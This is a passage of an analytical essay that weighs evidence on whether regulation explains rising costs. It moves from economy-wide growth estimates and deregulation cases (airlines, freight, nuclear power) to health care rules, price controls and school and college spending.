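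Even Bailey and Thomas's estimate implies a small effect. On their figures, doubling the rules on an industry would cut the number of new firms by about 3%, compared with a fall of about 15% in the national rate of openings.

### The cost of rules added since 1980

Coffey and colleagues estimated in 2016 that rules added since 1980 had slowed American economic growth by 0.8 percentage points a year. Without those rules, they calculated, the economy would have been nearly 25% larger in 2012, a difference of about $4 trillion, or $13,000 for every American.

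No one can observe an economy without those rules, so the figure comes from a model. In the model, a firm can use its workers to make goods or to find cheaper ways of making them. Rules can slow discovery by adding fixed costs such as compliance staff, by forbidding the cheapest methods, or by making research less productive. Because other firms in the industry learn from each discovery and build on it, a firm that invests a little less in research this year leaves the whole industry slightly further behind in every later year, and these small losses can add up to a quarter of the economy.

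The three economists fitted the model to 22 industries using data from 1977 to 2012. For each industry, they estimated how rules affected investment in equipment, buildings and intellectual property, as well as output per workplace and the number of workplaces relative to the population. Each industry had only 34 usable years of data, and some equations had 19 unknowns. To keep the estimates stable, they assumed that industries resemble one another, which pulls unusual results towards the average. They then held every industry's regulation score at its 1980 level and ran the model forward to 2012.

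The 22 industries studied include computer makers, truckers, insurers and doctors' offices, but no hospitals, schools, telephone companies or software publishers. The economy-wide figure is based on the assumption that the missing industries would have responded to regulation in the same way.

They also assumed that rules affect growth and not the other way round, although a fast-growing or troubled industry may attract new rules. To check this, they tested whether past changes in regulation helped to predict later changes in investment and output. Regulation helped in 61 of 110 tests, but investment and output helped to predict later regulation in 53. The economists read this as mild support for their assumption, but the results fit almost as well with legislators responding to what happens in an industry.

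The size of the effect is another reason for caution. According to the Chicago Fed, computers, software and telecommunications added about 0.4 points a year to productivity growth in American business between 1988 and 2023. The estimate would mean that new federal rules reduced growth by twice as much as these technologies raised it. The two figures aren't strictly comparable, since one covers GDP and the other total factor productivity, but the gap is wide. Because federal scores rose in most industries over these decades, the model may also attribute to rules the effects of other gradual changes, such as an ageing workforce.

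Coffey and his co-authors say that they did not weigh costs against benefits. Cleaner air counts in their results only where it raises GDP, for example by reducing workers' sick days.

The same three economists applied a similar method to freight in their 2026 paper. They estimated that 5% more restrictions on one type of transport would raise its costs and prices by 0.8% to 2.3% and reduce the freight it carries by 1.4% to 4.1%. Studying a single industry removes some confounders, but the result still depends on RegData's scores and many modelling steps. Freight also allows a more direct test, because Congress removed many of its rules in 1980.

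### What happened when governments removed rules

When an industry is deregulated, researchers can compare it before and after the change, or with the same industry in places that kept the old rules. Nearly all the well-known cases involve what economists call economic regulation, meaning control over prices and who may enter a market. Rules on health, safety and the environment mostly stayed in place.

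From 1938 the Civil Aeronautics Board decided which airlines could fly between American states, on which routes and at what fares. It had no power over airlines that stayed within one state, and those in California charged much less than the airlines it regulated for trips of similar length. The planes and the pilots' training were much the same, so the difference in fares helped persuade economists that the Board was keeping fares high. Reform had broad support, including from President Jimmy Carter, Senator Ted Kennedy and the consumer activist Ralph Nader (Broughel and Hahn 2020, *The Impact of Economic Regulation on Growth*). Congress passed the Airline Deregulation Act in 1978, and the Board closed in 1985.

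Inflation-adjusted fares fell, but they had been falling for decades as jets replaced propeller planes. The economist Alfred Kahn, who had chaired the Board when deregulation began, later estimated that fares were 10% to 18% lower than they would have been under the old formulas. He had a stake in the policy's success, but he at least tried to remove the earlier trend from his estimate.

Part of the saving came from fuller planes. When airlines could not compete on price, they competed by offering frequent flights, many of them half empty. A plane that carries 60 passengers instead of 50 needs no extra pilots, so output per pilot hour rises by 20%. That gain is limited by the number of seats. Helland and Tabarrok note that the speed and capacity of planes improved more slowly once jets were established, and describe the fall in fares since 1950 as modest.

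Airlines also show a problem with measuring regulation by counting words. The government kept its safety rules when it stopped controlling fares, and the industry was still in Davies's most regulated third two decades later. A researcher who relied on RegData alone would classify the best-known example of deregulation as one of the most heavily regulated industries.

Freight followed in 1980, when Congress loosened control of trucking and railways. The average price of moving a ton of rail freight fell in dollar terms from the early 1980s to the mid-2000s, while most other prices rose. Coffey and his co-authors cite research that found large productivity gains and cheaper shipping, and evidence that rail safety improved, partly because railways had more freedom to invest.

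In the late 1990s, many states opened up their electricity markets, and utilities sold almost half of the country's 103 nuclear reactors to companies that had to compete for customers. The rest stayed with utilities whose prices regulators set to cover their costs. Lucas Davis and Catherine Wolfram found in *Deregulation, Consolidation, and Efficiency* (2012) that reactors in the competitive markets produced about 10% more from the same capacity, mainly because their owners shut them down for shorter periods.

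The explanation is plausible, because a company that earns nothing while its reactor is idle has good reason to finish repairs quickly. But the sales also left a few large operators with many of the reactors, and their experience may account for part of the gain. The same federal safety regulator continued to oversee both groups, so the study is evidence about competition and prices, not safety rules.

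### The OECD's estimate for network industries

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a group of mostly rich countries, scores its members' rules on energy, transport and communications. These are called network industries because they rely on wires, tracks, pipes and routes. They supply about 20% of the inputs that other industries buy, according to the OECD's *New time series data shed light on regulatory trends* (2025). A rule that makes electricity or freight expensive therefore also raises costs for companies in many other industries.

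*Regulation and Growth* (Andrews, Égert and colleagues, 2025) used this fact to estimate the wider effects of reform. An aluminium smelter spends a much larger share of its budget on electricity than a law firm does, so if opening up the power market helps the economy, the smelter should gain more. The paper combined the scores with data on how much each industry buys from the networks and looked for that pattern across countries.

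Reforms between 1980 and 2023 raised labour productivity by an estimated 5% on average across the OECD. Manufacturing gained more than twice as much because it depends more on energy and transport. Rules that kept new firms out did the most harm. About half of the overall gain came between 1995 and 2005, when reform added about 0.25 percentage points a year to productivity growth. By the same estimates, the slower pace of reform after 2005 could explain up to a sixth of the later slowdown in productivity.

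This is better evidence than Davies's ranking because it uses rule changes that countries made at different times. It still has a likely confounder, since the decade with the largest gains was also when firms adopted the internet and mobile phones. An industry that spent heavily on telecommunications probably adopted computers early as well, so the method could count some of the gains from computers as effects of reform.

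Other cross-country studies have similar results. Broughel and Hahn reviewed 25 peer-reviewed studies that used OECD or World Bank scores, and most found that controls on entry, prices or employment slow growth. Some of those studies compare countries that differ much more than American industries do. Goldschlag and Tabarrok note that starting a simple firm in the Dominican Republic cost 4.6 times average income per person, compared with 0.5% of average income in the United States. Removing a barrier that large could transform an economy, but that would not show that rules explain the gap between American hospitals and American software.

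### How large the gains are beside computing

The table sets the effects of deregulation beside the growth of computing. The measures differ, so only the large differences between them matter.

| Change | Estimated effect | Period |
|---|---|---|
| US airline fares after deregulation | 10–18% lower | In total |
| Output of nuclear reactors sold into competitive markets | About 10% higher | In total |
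| Labour productivity after network reforms, OECD average | About 5% higher | 43 years |
| Information technology's contribution to US business productivity | About 15% | 35 years |
| Productivity in US computer and electronics manufacturing | 12.8% higher | Every year, 1987–2017 |

The OECD's 5% is equivalent to about 0.1 percentage points a year, a quarter of what information technology contributed in the United States. Computer and electronics makers would have taken about ten months to match the nuclear reactors' entire gain, and less than two years to match the airlines'.

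Deregulation seems to raise the level of productivity over some years, after which growth returns to roughly its old pace. Computing, by contrast, kept improving for decades. If light regulation explains the internet's record, it has to explain that steady growth, and the deregulated industries show little sign of it. Hospital prices roughly doubled between 2000 and 2025 on the more cautious index. If deregulation had cut them by 10% to 18%, as it did air fares, the saving would have offset between a fifth and about a third of that rise.

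Supporters of light regulation can reply that these cases miss the main benefit. Airlines and power stations already had their basic technology when the rules changed, so the gains came from running it better. If rules keep out new technology, as Andreessen claims, the loss could be much larger, and no study of an established industry would measure it. Telecommunications is the most likely example, because American regulators delayed cable and wireless services for years. But once those services arrived, they also benefited from cheaper chips, and researchers have struggled to separate that effect from the effect of regulators allowing them.

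Network industries may also be a poor guide to services that depend on skilled people. In *Regulation and growth reloaded*, Andrews and Égert studied rules on shops and professional services in 15 countries between 1998 and 2023, and judged that reform in these industries could still raise productivity substantially. Lawyers and accountants, like doctors, work under licences and sell their own time, so they are a closer comparison with medicine than airlines are.

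## Health care: what changes when the rules change

Governments regulate health care in several ways at once. Four matter most to the argument about cost, and they don't all push prices in the same direction.

| Kind of rule | What it controls | Likely effect on prices |
|---|---|---|
| Licensing and scope-of-practice laws | Who may treat patients, and what a nurse may do without a doctor | Higher, if the laws keep out capable staff |
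| Entry permits (certificate-of-need laws) | Whether a hospital or clinic may open, expand or buy equipment | Higher, if the laws protect existing hospitals |
| Drug and device approval | Which medicines and machines companies may sell | Higher, because trials are expensive and competitors arrive later |
| Price setting by public insurers | What doctors, hospitals and drug companies receive | Lower |

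### What insurance does to prices

Medicine would be an unusual market even without these rules. People want protection from bills they could not pay, so many would buy insurance whatever the law. Suppose a back scan costs a clinic $1,000 to provide and the insurer pays $900 of it. The patient pays only $100, so someone who expects $150 of benefit will still have the scan, and the clinic has little reason to advertise a lower price.

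The best evidence comes from an experiment that the RAND Corporation, a research institute, ran between 1974 and 1982. It randomly assigned families to insurance plans ranging from free care to one under which they paid 95% of their bills up to a yearly limit. Health spending was about 30% lower for families on the least generous plan than for those with free care, and for most people the difference had no measurable effect on health. But free care helped some poorer patients, notably those with high blood pressure.

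Patients also struggle to judge which treatments they need. Helland and Tabarrok cite research showing that rates of spinal surgery vary sixfold across the United States and that differences between patients explain only about 10% of the variation. Places with more surgery don't get better results. A patient with a bad back mostly has to trust the surgeon, who may earn more by operating.

States set their own rules for licensing and market entry. Researchers can therefore compare states with similar medicine but different rules to separate the effects of the rules from those of insurance and patients' lack of medical knowledge.

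### Permits to open a hospital or clinic

More than 30 states can require anyone opening or expanding a medical service to prove that the area needs it, according to Tradeoffs' *High Health Care Costs Are Fueling a New Fight Over Old Laws* (2026). Gertie, a bagel shop in Brooklyn, didn't have to prove that its area needed more bagels before it opened.

New York passed the first of these laws in 1964, and Congress pressed other states to follow in the mid-1970s. At the time, insurers and government programmes repaid hospitals for most of what they spent, so a hospital could build too many beds, fill them with patients who didn't need hospital care and still be repaid. Medicare removed much of that incentive in 1983, when it began paying a fixed sum for each diagnosis. Congress repealed its law in 1986, but 35 states and the District of Columbia still required entry permits in January 2024.

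*What are the Impacts of Certificate-of-Need Laws?* (Courtemanche and Garuccio, 2026) describes how a certificate-of-need application works in Connecticut. The applicant publishes a notice in a newspaper, files the forms, and waits up to 30 days for officials to check that the forms are complete and up to 90 more for a decision. If any three people ask in writing, the state must hold a public hearing. Of the 38 states with certificate-of-need laws, 32 let outsiders intervene, including competitors. In North Carolina, one consulting firm charged at least $27,000 for help with an application and a hearing, and up to $300,000 for appeals.

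Letting competitors object to an application invites regulatory capture. Slivinski and Mitchell (2026) liken the system to central planning in *Certificate of Need*, a briefing for the free-market Cato Institute. In June 2026 Rhode Island dropped its permit requirement for many services and limited which competitors can challenge or delay an application, according to the Knee Regulatory Research Center's *Rhode Island's Reform to Health Care Regulations Deliver a Win for Patients* (2026).

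Economists estimate the effect of repeal by comparing the change in states that repealed their laws with the change in states that kept them. If one state goes from 10 clinics to 15 after repeal while similar states go from 10 to 12, they attribute three of the five new clinics to repeal. The method assumes that without repeal, the first state would have changed as much as the others did.

The clearest results concern surgery centres, where patients have operations such as knee repairs and go home the same day. *The Causal Effect of Repealing Certificate-of-Need Laws for Ambulatory Surgical Centers* (2024), by Thomas Stratmann and colleagues, examines six states that stopped requiring permits for these centres. The number of centres per person rose by 44% to 47%, and roughly doubled in rural areas. Stratmann's team found no evidence of extra closures among rural hospitals, which defenders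 of the laws fear will lose their most profitable patients to the centres. But closures are rare, and Courtemanche and Garuccio calculate that the data could not rule out that repeal more than doubled them.

Hospitals responded much less than surgery centres. *Rural Healthcare Access and Supply Constraints* (Melo, Sigaud and colleagues, 2024) compares five states that repealed their hospital permit laws between 1995 and 2016 with 29 states and the District of Columbia, which kept theirs. Repeal raised the number of hospitals per person by about 4% in both rural and urban areas, starting three to six years later. But beds per person fell by 4.9% in rural areas and 8% in urban ones. Melo and colleagues, three of whom have posts at the Mercatus Center, interpret the smaller hospitals as a sign of competition. Neither side of the debate would have predicted the fall in beds, since the lawmakers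 behind the permits expected free entry to bring too many beds and critics say the permits make beds scarce.

There is little evidence that having more providers lowers prices, though it should. Courtemanche and Garuccio found no price study that convincingly separates the effect of permits from other differences between states, and the existing studies disagree. Hospitals in permit states had an average operating margin of 5.1% in 2024, compared with 5.9% in states without permits. If permits let hospitals charge what they liked, the margin should be higher in permit states. The Kentucky Hospital Association, which has opposed repeal, paid for Courtemanche and Garuccio's review.

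Estimates of what certificate-of-need laws cost range widely. Bailey and Shakya, in *The Impact of Repealing Certificate of Need Laws on Healthcare Spending*, find that repeal cut health spending by about one percentage point of state GDP, or 7.6%. They calculate that repeal in every remaining state would save $123 billion a year. Conover and Bailey (2020), in *Certificate of need laws*, reviewed 90 articles and put the laws' net cost to society at only $302 million a year, with wide uncertainty. The first figure is about 400 times the second, though they measure different things, because some of the spending lost to repeal would have bought care that patients valued. Measuring spending as a share of GDP also means that events outside health care can affect the first estimate. North Dakota repealed its law in 1995 and later had an oil boom, which would have shrunk health care's share of its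 economy even without repeal.

The laws may also prevent some waste. Horwitz, Nichols and colleagues (2024), in *Technology Regulation Reconsidered*, compared Medicare patients on either side of state borders. Patients in states that required permits for scanners had considerably fewer scans of little medical value, while the difference in useful scans was much smaller or absent.

Studies of patients' health don't show large gains from repeal. After Pennsylvania ended its permits in 1996, more heart operations went to the better surgeons, but *Input Constraints and the Efficiency of Entry* (Cutler, Huckman and Kolstad, 2009) concludes that the benefits and costs of the new programmes roughly cancelled out. *The Relationship Between Certificate of Need Laws and Mortality* (Cantor, Horwitz and colleagues, 2025) found that cancer deaths, mainly from lung cancer, fell in the short run after repeals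 between 1979 and 2004, while overall death rates and deaths from heart disease did not change. Lung cancer deaths depend heavily on how many people smoked decades earlier, so repeal may not have caused that fall.

### Letting nurses do more

Nurse practitioners are nurses with graduate training who can diagnose illnesses and prescribe drugs. Some states let them work independently, and others require a doctor to supervise them or work with them. The United States now has about one nurse practitioner for every three doctors.

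In *Relaxing Occupational Licensing Requirements*, Kleiner, Marier and colleagues (2016) found from insurance claims that stricter rules on nurse practitioners add 3% to 16% to the price of a routine check-up for a healthy child, with no sign of better quality or safety. Letting nurse practitioners work independently raised their pay and lowered doctors', which suggests that the two compete for the same work. *The effects of occupational licensing reform for nurse practitioners on children's health* found that parents rated their children's health higher after states granted this independence, though the study relies on parents' opinions rather than medical tests.

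Ahn (2025), in *The Impact of Nurse Practitioner Autonomy on Patient Sorting and Health Outcomes*, found that when nurse practitioners gained independence, people with several chronic conditions shifted towards them and diagnoses of common chronic diseases rose. Diagnoses may have risen because nurse practitioners caught illnesses that doctors had missed, or because patients found it easier to get an appointment.

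Results are less favourable in emergency departments, where cases are harder. In December 2016 the Veterans Health Administration, the federal health system for former members of the armed forces, began letting its nurse practitioners work without supervision. *The Productivity of Professions* (Chan and Chen, 2022) uses 1.1 million visits to compare patients who came to the same department at similar times but happened to arrive when more or fewer nurse practitioners were on duty. Comparing nurse practitioners' patients directly with doctors' patients would be misleading, because nurse practitioners tend to get the healthier ones.

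Patients treated by nurse practitioners stayed 11% longer, and their emergency care cost 7% more. They were also 20% more likely to be admitted to hospital within 30 days for a problem that good care might have prevented. The study found no clear difference in deaths. Nurse practitioners earn about half as much as the doctors, but Chan and Chen estimate that sending them a quarter of all patients would still cost the system an extra $129 million a year. Giving them only the simplest quarter of cases would cut that extra cost to about a fifth of the amount.

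Productivity varied more within each profession than between the two. A provider at the 25th percentile generated about $900,000 more medical spending a year than one at the 75th, roughly three times the average gap between nurse practitioners and doctors. A randomly chosen nurse practitioner outperformed a randomly chosen doctor 38% of the time. A medical licence is therefore a useful but rough guide to a provider's productivity. The case for letting nurse practitioners do more is strongest for routine work such as child check-ups.

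Licensing could also raise costs by limiting the number of doctors, but a tightening limit cannot be the whole explanation, because Helland and Tabarrok report that the number of doctors per person has more than doubled since 1960. Doctors' incomes have also tripled, so their total pay per resident has risen about sixfold. Looser licensing might still have produced even more doctors at lower pay.

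### Drug and device approval

Until 1962, an American drug company had to show the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) only that a new medicine was safe. That year, after the sedative thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of babies abroad, Congress also required proof from controlled trials that a drug works. The FDA had kept thalidomide off the American market under the older law.

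Sam Peltzman's *An Evaluation of Consumer Protection Legislation* (1973) found that the number of new drugs fell by more than half after the law changed. Peltzman saw little evidence that the missing drugs would have been less effective than those that still reached the market. Drug research also became less productive in Britain during the 1960s, but the decline was smaller, so the law probably caused only part of the fall.

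Evidence on the speed of approval is clearer. From 1992 drug companies paid fees that let the FDA hire more reviewers, and reviews became faster. Tomas Philipson and colleagues (2008), in *Cost-Benefit Analysis of the FDA*, estimated that quicker access to new drugs saved at least 140,000 years of life. Drugs that the FDA approved in this period and later withdrew for safety reasons caused the loss of at most 56,000 years of life. This is a good argument for faster reviews but not for abolishing them, because companies still had to run the trials.

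Evidence on medical devices partly supports the claim that rules slow new technology. Ariel Stern (2017), in *Innovation under Regulatory Uncertainty*, found that the first company to seek approval for a new type of high-risk device waited about a third longer than the companies that followed. The inventor bears this extra delay, and imitators benefit from what the FDA has learned.

FDA approval doesn't by itself make a drug expensive. About nine in ten American prescriptions are for generic drugs, which also need approval and usually sell for a small fraction of the original's price. Prices are highest in the years when a patent or similar exclusive right keeps competitors out.

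### Surgery that patients pay for themselves

Supporters of free markets often point to cosmetic surgery and laser eye surgery, which insurance rarely covers. In 2019, Scott Sumner discussed Mark Perry's figures on Econlib, which showed that cosmetic surgery prices had risen 32% while consumer prices rose 47%. Other medical prices rose much faster.

Sumner noticed that this does little to support the case against licensing. As in other branches of medicine, cosmetic surgeons need long training, and the law stops nurses from doing some of their work. The main difference is who pays. Sumner had expected subsidies and insurance mainly to increase the number of operations, but he concluded that they must also raise prices a great deal.

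Other differences could explain some of the gap. People who want a facelift can wait, compare surgeons or travel abroad, unlike someone having a heart attack. The cosmetic surgery industry's price surveys usually report only the surgeon's fee, leaving out anaesthesia and the operating room, while hospital charges are the fastest-rising part of medicine.

Paying out of pocket doesn't guarantee low prices either. Kling pointed out that vets' prices have risen. When a reader brought up vets' prices, Sumner answered that regulation severely limits the number of vets. The reader replied that plastic surgeons have to train even longer, so limits on supply can't easily explain why vets' prices soared and plastic surgeons' didn't.

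Laser eye surgery has cost roughly $2,000 to $2,500 an eye for most of the past two decades, so its price has fallen after inflation. It is regulated, since the FDA approves the lasers and a licensed eye surgeon uses them. A machine reshapes the eye in under a minute, so the Baumol effect should raise the price of the surgery less than the price of a hospital stay. In studies that the FDA helped to run, more than 95% of patients were satisfied with their vision, but up to 46% of those who had no symptoms such as glare or halos before surgery had at least one after three months.

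### Countries that control prices

Medicare sets the fees it pays hospitals, while private insurers negotiate theirs. RAND found that in 2022 private insurers paid American hospitals about two and a half times what Medicare would have paid for the same services. The staff, buildings and licensing laws were the same, so this is good evidence that price setting lowers prices.

In *In the Shadow of a Giant*, Jeffrey Clemens and Joshua Gottlieb (2017) found that when Medicare raised a doctor's fee by $1, private insurers' fees for the same service rose by about $1.16. Hospitals describe the opposite pattern, saying they charge private patients more because Medicare pays too little. Low fees do reduce the amount of care, though. In an earlier study, the same economists found that a 2% rise in Medicare's fees led doctors to provide about 3% more care.

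Most rich countries control health care prices for nearly everyone, through a public insurer, negotiated fees or fixed budgets. *Health Care Spending in the United States and Other High-Income Countries*, by Irene Papanicolas and colleagues (2018), compared the United States with ten of them, including Britain, Germany and Japan. In 2016 Americans spent 17.8% of GDP on health care, and the other countries spent between 9.6% and 12.4%. Americans did not use much more care but paid more for it. An American family doctor earned about $218,000 a year, compared with $87,000 to $154,000 in the other countries.

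Paperwork is part of the difference. Each American office-based doctor needs 2.2 administrative workers, about twice as many as in Canada, according to Helland and Tabarrok. They blame the number of insurers, their complicated payment systems and the need to coordinate separate providers.

Lower health spending abroad is evidence against a simple link between regulation and cost. The other ten governments also license doctors, approve drugs and usually plan hospital building, and they control prices as well. If more regulation always meant higher costs, their health care would be more expensive, but it takes a share of national income at least 30% smaller.

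Andreessen could reply that America has the worst combination, with large subsidies, restricted supply and few limits on price. American doctors usually complete a four-year degree before medical school, while many European students start medicine at 18. In the town with ten dentists, a legal maximum of $100 would have stopped the subsidy from doubling the price. But it would not have added any appointments, and patients would have queued, as they do for many operations in Britain and Canada. Price controls may also slow the development of new drugs, since much of the profit that pays for research comes from American buyers.

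Price control seems to affect the level of health spending more than its growth, which Kling notes has been similar in most rich countries. Helland and Tabarrok report that real American spending per person rose from $1,185 in 1960 to $10,363 in 2016. Growth slowed from 6.2% a year in the 1960s to less than 2% a year towards the end of the period. They argue that spending followed national income through all the changes in the health care system.

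They also find that health spending rose 2.4% for every 1% rise in American income over these decades, but was only 1.4% higher for every 1% of extra income across other rich countries in 2016. The comparison isn't fair, because the American figure covers half a century of new treatments, while the other is based on countries that all had much the same medicine available.

### The price of treating a disease

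Suppose heart patients used to spend ten days in hospital at $1,000 a day and now spend four days at $2,000. An index of hospital-day prices would double, but the price of the treatment would fall from $10,000 to $8,000. If more patients also survive, the price of a good outcome has fallen further.

David Cutler and three colleagues applied this idea to heart attacks in *Are Medical Prices Declining?* (1998). They found that the official method overstated price growth by about three percentage points a year between 1983 and 1994. After putting a dollar value on the extra time patients lived, they estimated that the price of treating a heart attack fell about 1% a year after inflation.

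Abe Dunn and colleagues (2022) extended the approach to many conditions in *Are Medical Care Prices Still Declining?*, using more than 8,000 studies of what treatments cost and achieve. Official figures show medical prices rising 0.5% a year faster than general inflation between 2000 and 2017, or 9% over the 17 years. After adjustment for better treatment, prices fell 1.3% a year relative to inflation, or 20% over the same period.

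Productivity looks better too. In *A Satellite Account for Health in the United States* (2022), Cutler and another team measured spending and health outcomes for 80 conditions among older Americans between 1999 and 2012 and found that productivity grew 1.5% a year. The Chicago Fed reports growth of 0.31% a year for American business outside information technology, but the two figures aren't directly comparable because the health figure includes the value patients place on longer and better lives.

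These estimates depend on the value of a year of life, and on how much of the improvement medicine caused. Using a common value of $200,000 a year, Helland and Tabarrok calculate that the roughly $3,000 more per person that America spends than other rich countries would pay for itself if it added about five and a half days of life each year. That benefit is hard to show because Americans die younger than people in those countries, although guns, car crashes, obesity and drug overdoses also shorten American lives.

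Cutler's team found that productivity in heart disease care grew very quickly, while care for bones, joints and muscles, including bad backs, became more expensive without improving patients' health. Heart specialists and back surgeons often work in the same hospitals, under the same licensing laws and Medicare fee system, so those rules can't easily explain why one kind of care improved and the other didn't. Heart patients gained cheap drugs such as statins, which lower cholesterol and which the FDA approved based on controlled trials, but researchers have found nothing comparable for bad backs.

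## Education: rules, subsidies and the cost of teaching

Medicine got better at keeping heart patients alive as it became more expensive, but it is harder to say what Americans got for the extra money they put into schools. Helland and Tabarrok report that public schools spent $2,311 per pupil in 1950 and $12,673 in 2013, both in 2015 dollars. A separate inflation-adjusted series from the Economic Policy Institute, a think tank with trade union funding, shows spending falling about 9% between 2009 and 2013 and then rising 19% by 2021. Joining the two series puts spending in 2021 at roughly six and a half times its 1950 level. Moore and Nelson's *Revenues and Expenditures for Public Elementary and Secondary Education* (2026) reports that running costs, which leave out new buildings and debt interest, rose 3.1% in 2023–24 to $17,644 per pupil.

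Meanwhile, the average maths score of 17-year-olds on the government's long-running national test rose by only about 3% between 1978 and 2012. Other results from the same test are better than this figure, which people often cite as proof that the extra spending achieved nothing. The average for 13-year-olds rose from 264 points out of 500 to 285 over those years, before slipping to 280 in 2020 and 271 in 2023. Among 17-year-olds, Black pupils gained 20 points, Hispanic pupils 18 and white pupils 8. The overall average rose by only 6 because groups with lower averages made up a growing share of pupils. These gains look small beside the growth in spending, though a score out of 500 could not have grown fivefold.

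### Where the schools' extra money went

Between 1980 and 2007, the number of school employees per 100 pupils rose 25%, from 10 to 12.5, while real spending per pupil doubled from $6,920 to $13,992. Spending per employee rose 62%, from $69,200 to about $112,000. If schools had hired the extra staff at the 1980 cost, spending would have risen by $1,730 per pupil, about a quarter of the actual increase. Helland and Tabarrok attribute most of the rest to the rising price of skilled labour (the Baumol effect). If they are right, schools mostly paid more for the same amount of teaching, and test scores should not have been expected to rise in step with spending.

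But spending per employee covers health insurance and pensions as well as wages, and also textbooks, heating and buildings. The National Center for Education Statistics (2025), the Education Department's statistical agency, breaks down running costs per pupil, shown here in 2024–25 dollars.

| Running costs per pupil | 1990–91 | 2022–23 | Share of the increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Salaries | $7,642 | $9,424 | 30% |
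| Employee benefits | $1,955 | $4,103 | 36% |
| Services bought from outside | $943 | $2,227 | 22% |
| Everything else | $1,092 | $1,799 | 12% |
| Total | $11,632 | $17,553 | |

Benefits more than doubled and added more to costs than salaries did. Since health insurance is a large part of benefits, some of the rise in education costs comes from the rising cost of medicine.

Baumol's theory, in which schools must raise pay to keep up with other employers, does not fit teachers' pay well over the past three decades. Teachers' weekly wages fell 6.2% after inflation in that time, while other graduates' wages rose 28.8%, according to the Economic Policy Institute's *The teacher pay penalty remained high in 2025*. Teachers now earn about 25% less than similar graduates, or 14.5% less once benefits are included. The theory fits the mid-twentieth century better. Spending on instruction per teacher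 rose 2.6-fold between 1950 and 2013, with by far the fastest growth before 1970.

More recently, schools have mostly added staff. According to Edunomics Lab figures in California Insider's *Why Public Schools Have More Staff, Fewer Students*, enrolment fell 1.9% between 2015 and 2025 while staff numbers rose 11.8%, which left schools with 14% more staff per pupil. For the earlier period from 1970 to 1990, Reason's *Student Fees* summarises work by the economists Eric Hanushek and Steven Rivkin, who found that a fall in pupils per teacher explained 85% of the growth in instructional salaries per pupil.

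Researchers disagree about who the extra staff are. Most of the recent additions are not teachers, according to Chalkbeat's *Schools are adding adults even as they lose students* (2026), and *The Productivity Trend for K-12 Public Schools Is Worse* cites earlier research that put most of the growth among support staff and classroom aides. Helland and Tabarrok find that teachers per pupil grew at least as fast as other staff after 1980, but they count classroom aides as teachers. Administrators are not the main reason for the growth by either count. School and district administration fell from 8.6% of running costs in 1990–91 to 7.5% in 2022–23.

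Special education accounts for about 40% of the staff that schools added between 2007 and 2023, according to Education Next's *The Propulsive Growth of Non-Teaching School Staff*. Federal law has required public schools to provide suitable teaching for disabled children since 1975, so this rule plausibly raised costs. It also gave an education to children whom many schools had turned away, a benefit that barely shows up in average test scores.

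### What colleges charge and what they spend

A college has a listed price, a net price after grants, and a cost, which is what it spends on teaching each student. The latest listed and net prices come from the College Board's *Trends in College Pricing and Student Aid 2026*, by Ma, Warner and Edwards. The net prices below cover first-time, full-time students.

| Type of college | Listed tuition, 2026–27 | Real change since 2016–17 | Tuition after grants, 2026–27 |
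|---|---|---|---|
| Public two-year, local students | $4,210 | −12% | Nothing |
| Public four-year, in-state students | $12,290 | −8% | $1,920 |
| Private non-profit four-year | $46,350 | None | $17,280 |

Real tuition is no longer rising at most colleges. The listed price at public four-year colleges roughly doubled in the 20 years to 2016–17 and has since fallen. Net tuition there peaked at $4,600 in 2012–13 and is now less than half that. Listed prices at public colleges rose slightly faster than inflation in 2025–26 (Watson, *College Tuition Rises Above Inflation for First Time in Five Years*), but more slowly than inflation the next year. The tuition line on Perry's chart follows published fees and shows little of these changes. Barnum (2026), in *The surprising truth about those soaring college tuition prices*, finds that politicians and newspapers still describe college costs as "skyrocketing".

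College can still be hard to afford. After grants, in-state students at public four-year colleges need about $16,350 a year for tuition, housing and food (Palmer, *Net College Tuition Prices Keep Falling*, 2026). Even with loans, students at these colleges were $1,801 short on average in 2023–24 (Sanchez, *NCAN Data Finds College Becoming Even Less Affordable*, 2026). But most of the $16,350 is for housing and food.

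The price students pay can also fall without teaching becoming cheaper. Between 2018–19 and 2023–24, colleges of every type took in less tuition per student and more government money, so taxpayers covered more of the cost. Spending per student fell slightly at public research universities, held steady at private ones and rose at other public colleges. Between 2000 and 2015, by contrast, students' share of costs at public colleges rose from about 50% to nearly 75%, according to Helland and Tabarrok. Much of the rise in tuition that people blame on runaway spending therefore came from costs shifting from taxpayers to students.

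Administration and buildings did not take a growing share of spending at public colleges between 1980 and 2014, although administrators and amenities such as climbing walls are often blamed for rising costs. Administration's share stayed at about 16%, ranging from 15.7% to 17%, while the share going to buildings and equipment fell from 9% to about 7%. Spending on administration still rose every year as budgets grew, but no faster than other spending.

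### What the rules cost

*The Cost of Federal Regulatory Compliance in Higher Education* (Vanderbilt University and Boston Consulting Group, 2015) examined 13 institutions and estimated that complying with federal rules took 3% to 11% of their non-hospital operating expenses, with a median of 6.4%. Vanderbilt was at the top of the range. Senator Lamar Alexander equated its compliance costs with $11,000 of tuition per student, which was misleading because most of that money went on rules for federally funded research.

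Universities that want lighter rules have an interest in a high estimate, but even this one is small compared with the growth in prices. If colleges had faced no federal rules in 1980, rules that account for 6.4% of their costs would have raised those costs by about 7%. The real price of college, including room and board, more than doubled between 1980 and 2015. The estimate leaves out savings from any cheaper ways of teaching that the rules prevented.

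Accreditation is the rule most likely to have kept new colleges out. Students can spend federal grants and loans only at a college approved by a recognised accreditor, usually a private association. These associations rely on staff from existing colleges to judge applicants, so a new college has to satisfy its future competitors. It often also has to teach for some time before its students can get federal aid.

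In 2005 Bridgepoint Education entered the market faster by buying an accredited Catholic college in Iowa with about 300 students. It kept the accreditation and renamed the college Ashford University. Five years later Ashford had more than 70,000 students, nearly all of them online. Senate investigators found that over 80% of the company's students who began a two-year degree in 2008–09 had left by September 2010. *Education Should Strengthen Oversight of Schools and Accreditors* (Government Accountability Office, 2014) found that accreditors had withdrawn approval from only about 1% of colleges in four and a half years. So accreditation seems to do more to keep new colleges out than to stop bad ones from operating, which fits the theory of regulatory capture. Economists still lack a convincing estimate of how much accreditation adds to tuition.

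For schools, the closest equivalent is the teaching licence. *Does Teacher Testing Raise Teacher Quality?* (Joshua Angrist and Jonathan Guryan, 2008) compares states that made new teachers pass a test with states that didn't. Testing was associated with higher pay but not with better-qualified teachers. Most estimates suggest that teachers' unions, which Andreessen also blames, raise pay by only about 5%, too little to explain decades of rising costs.

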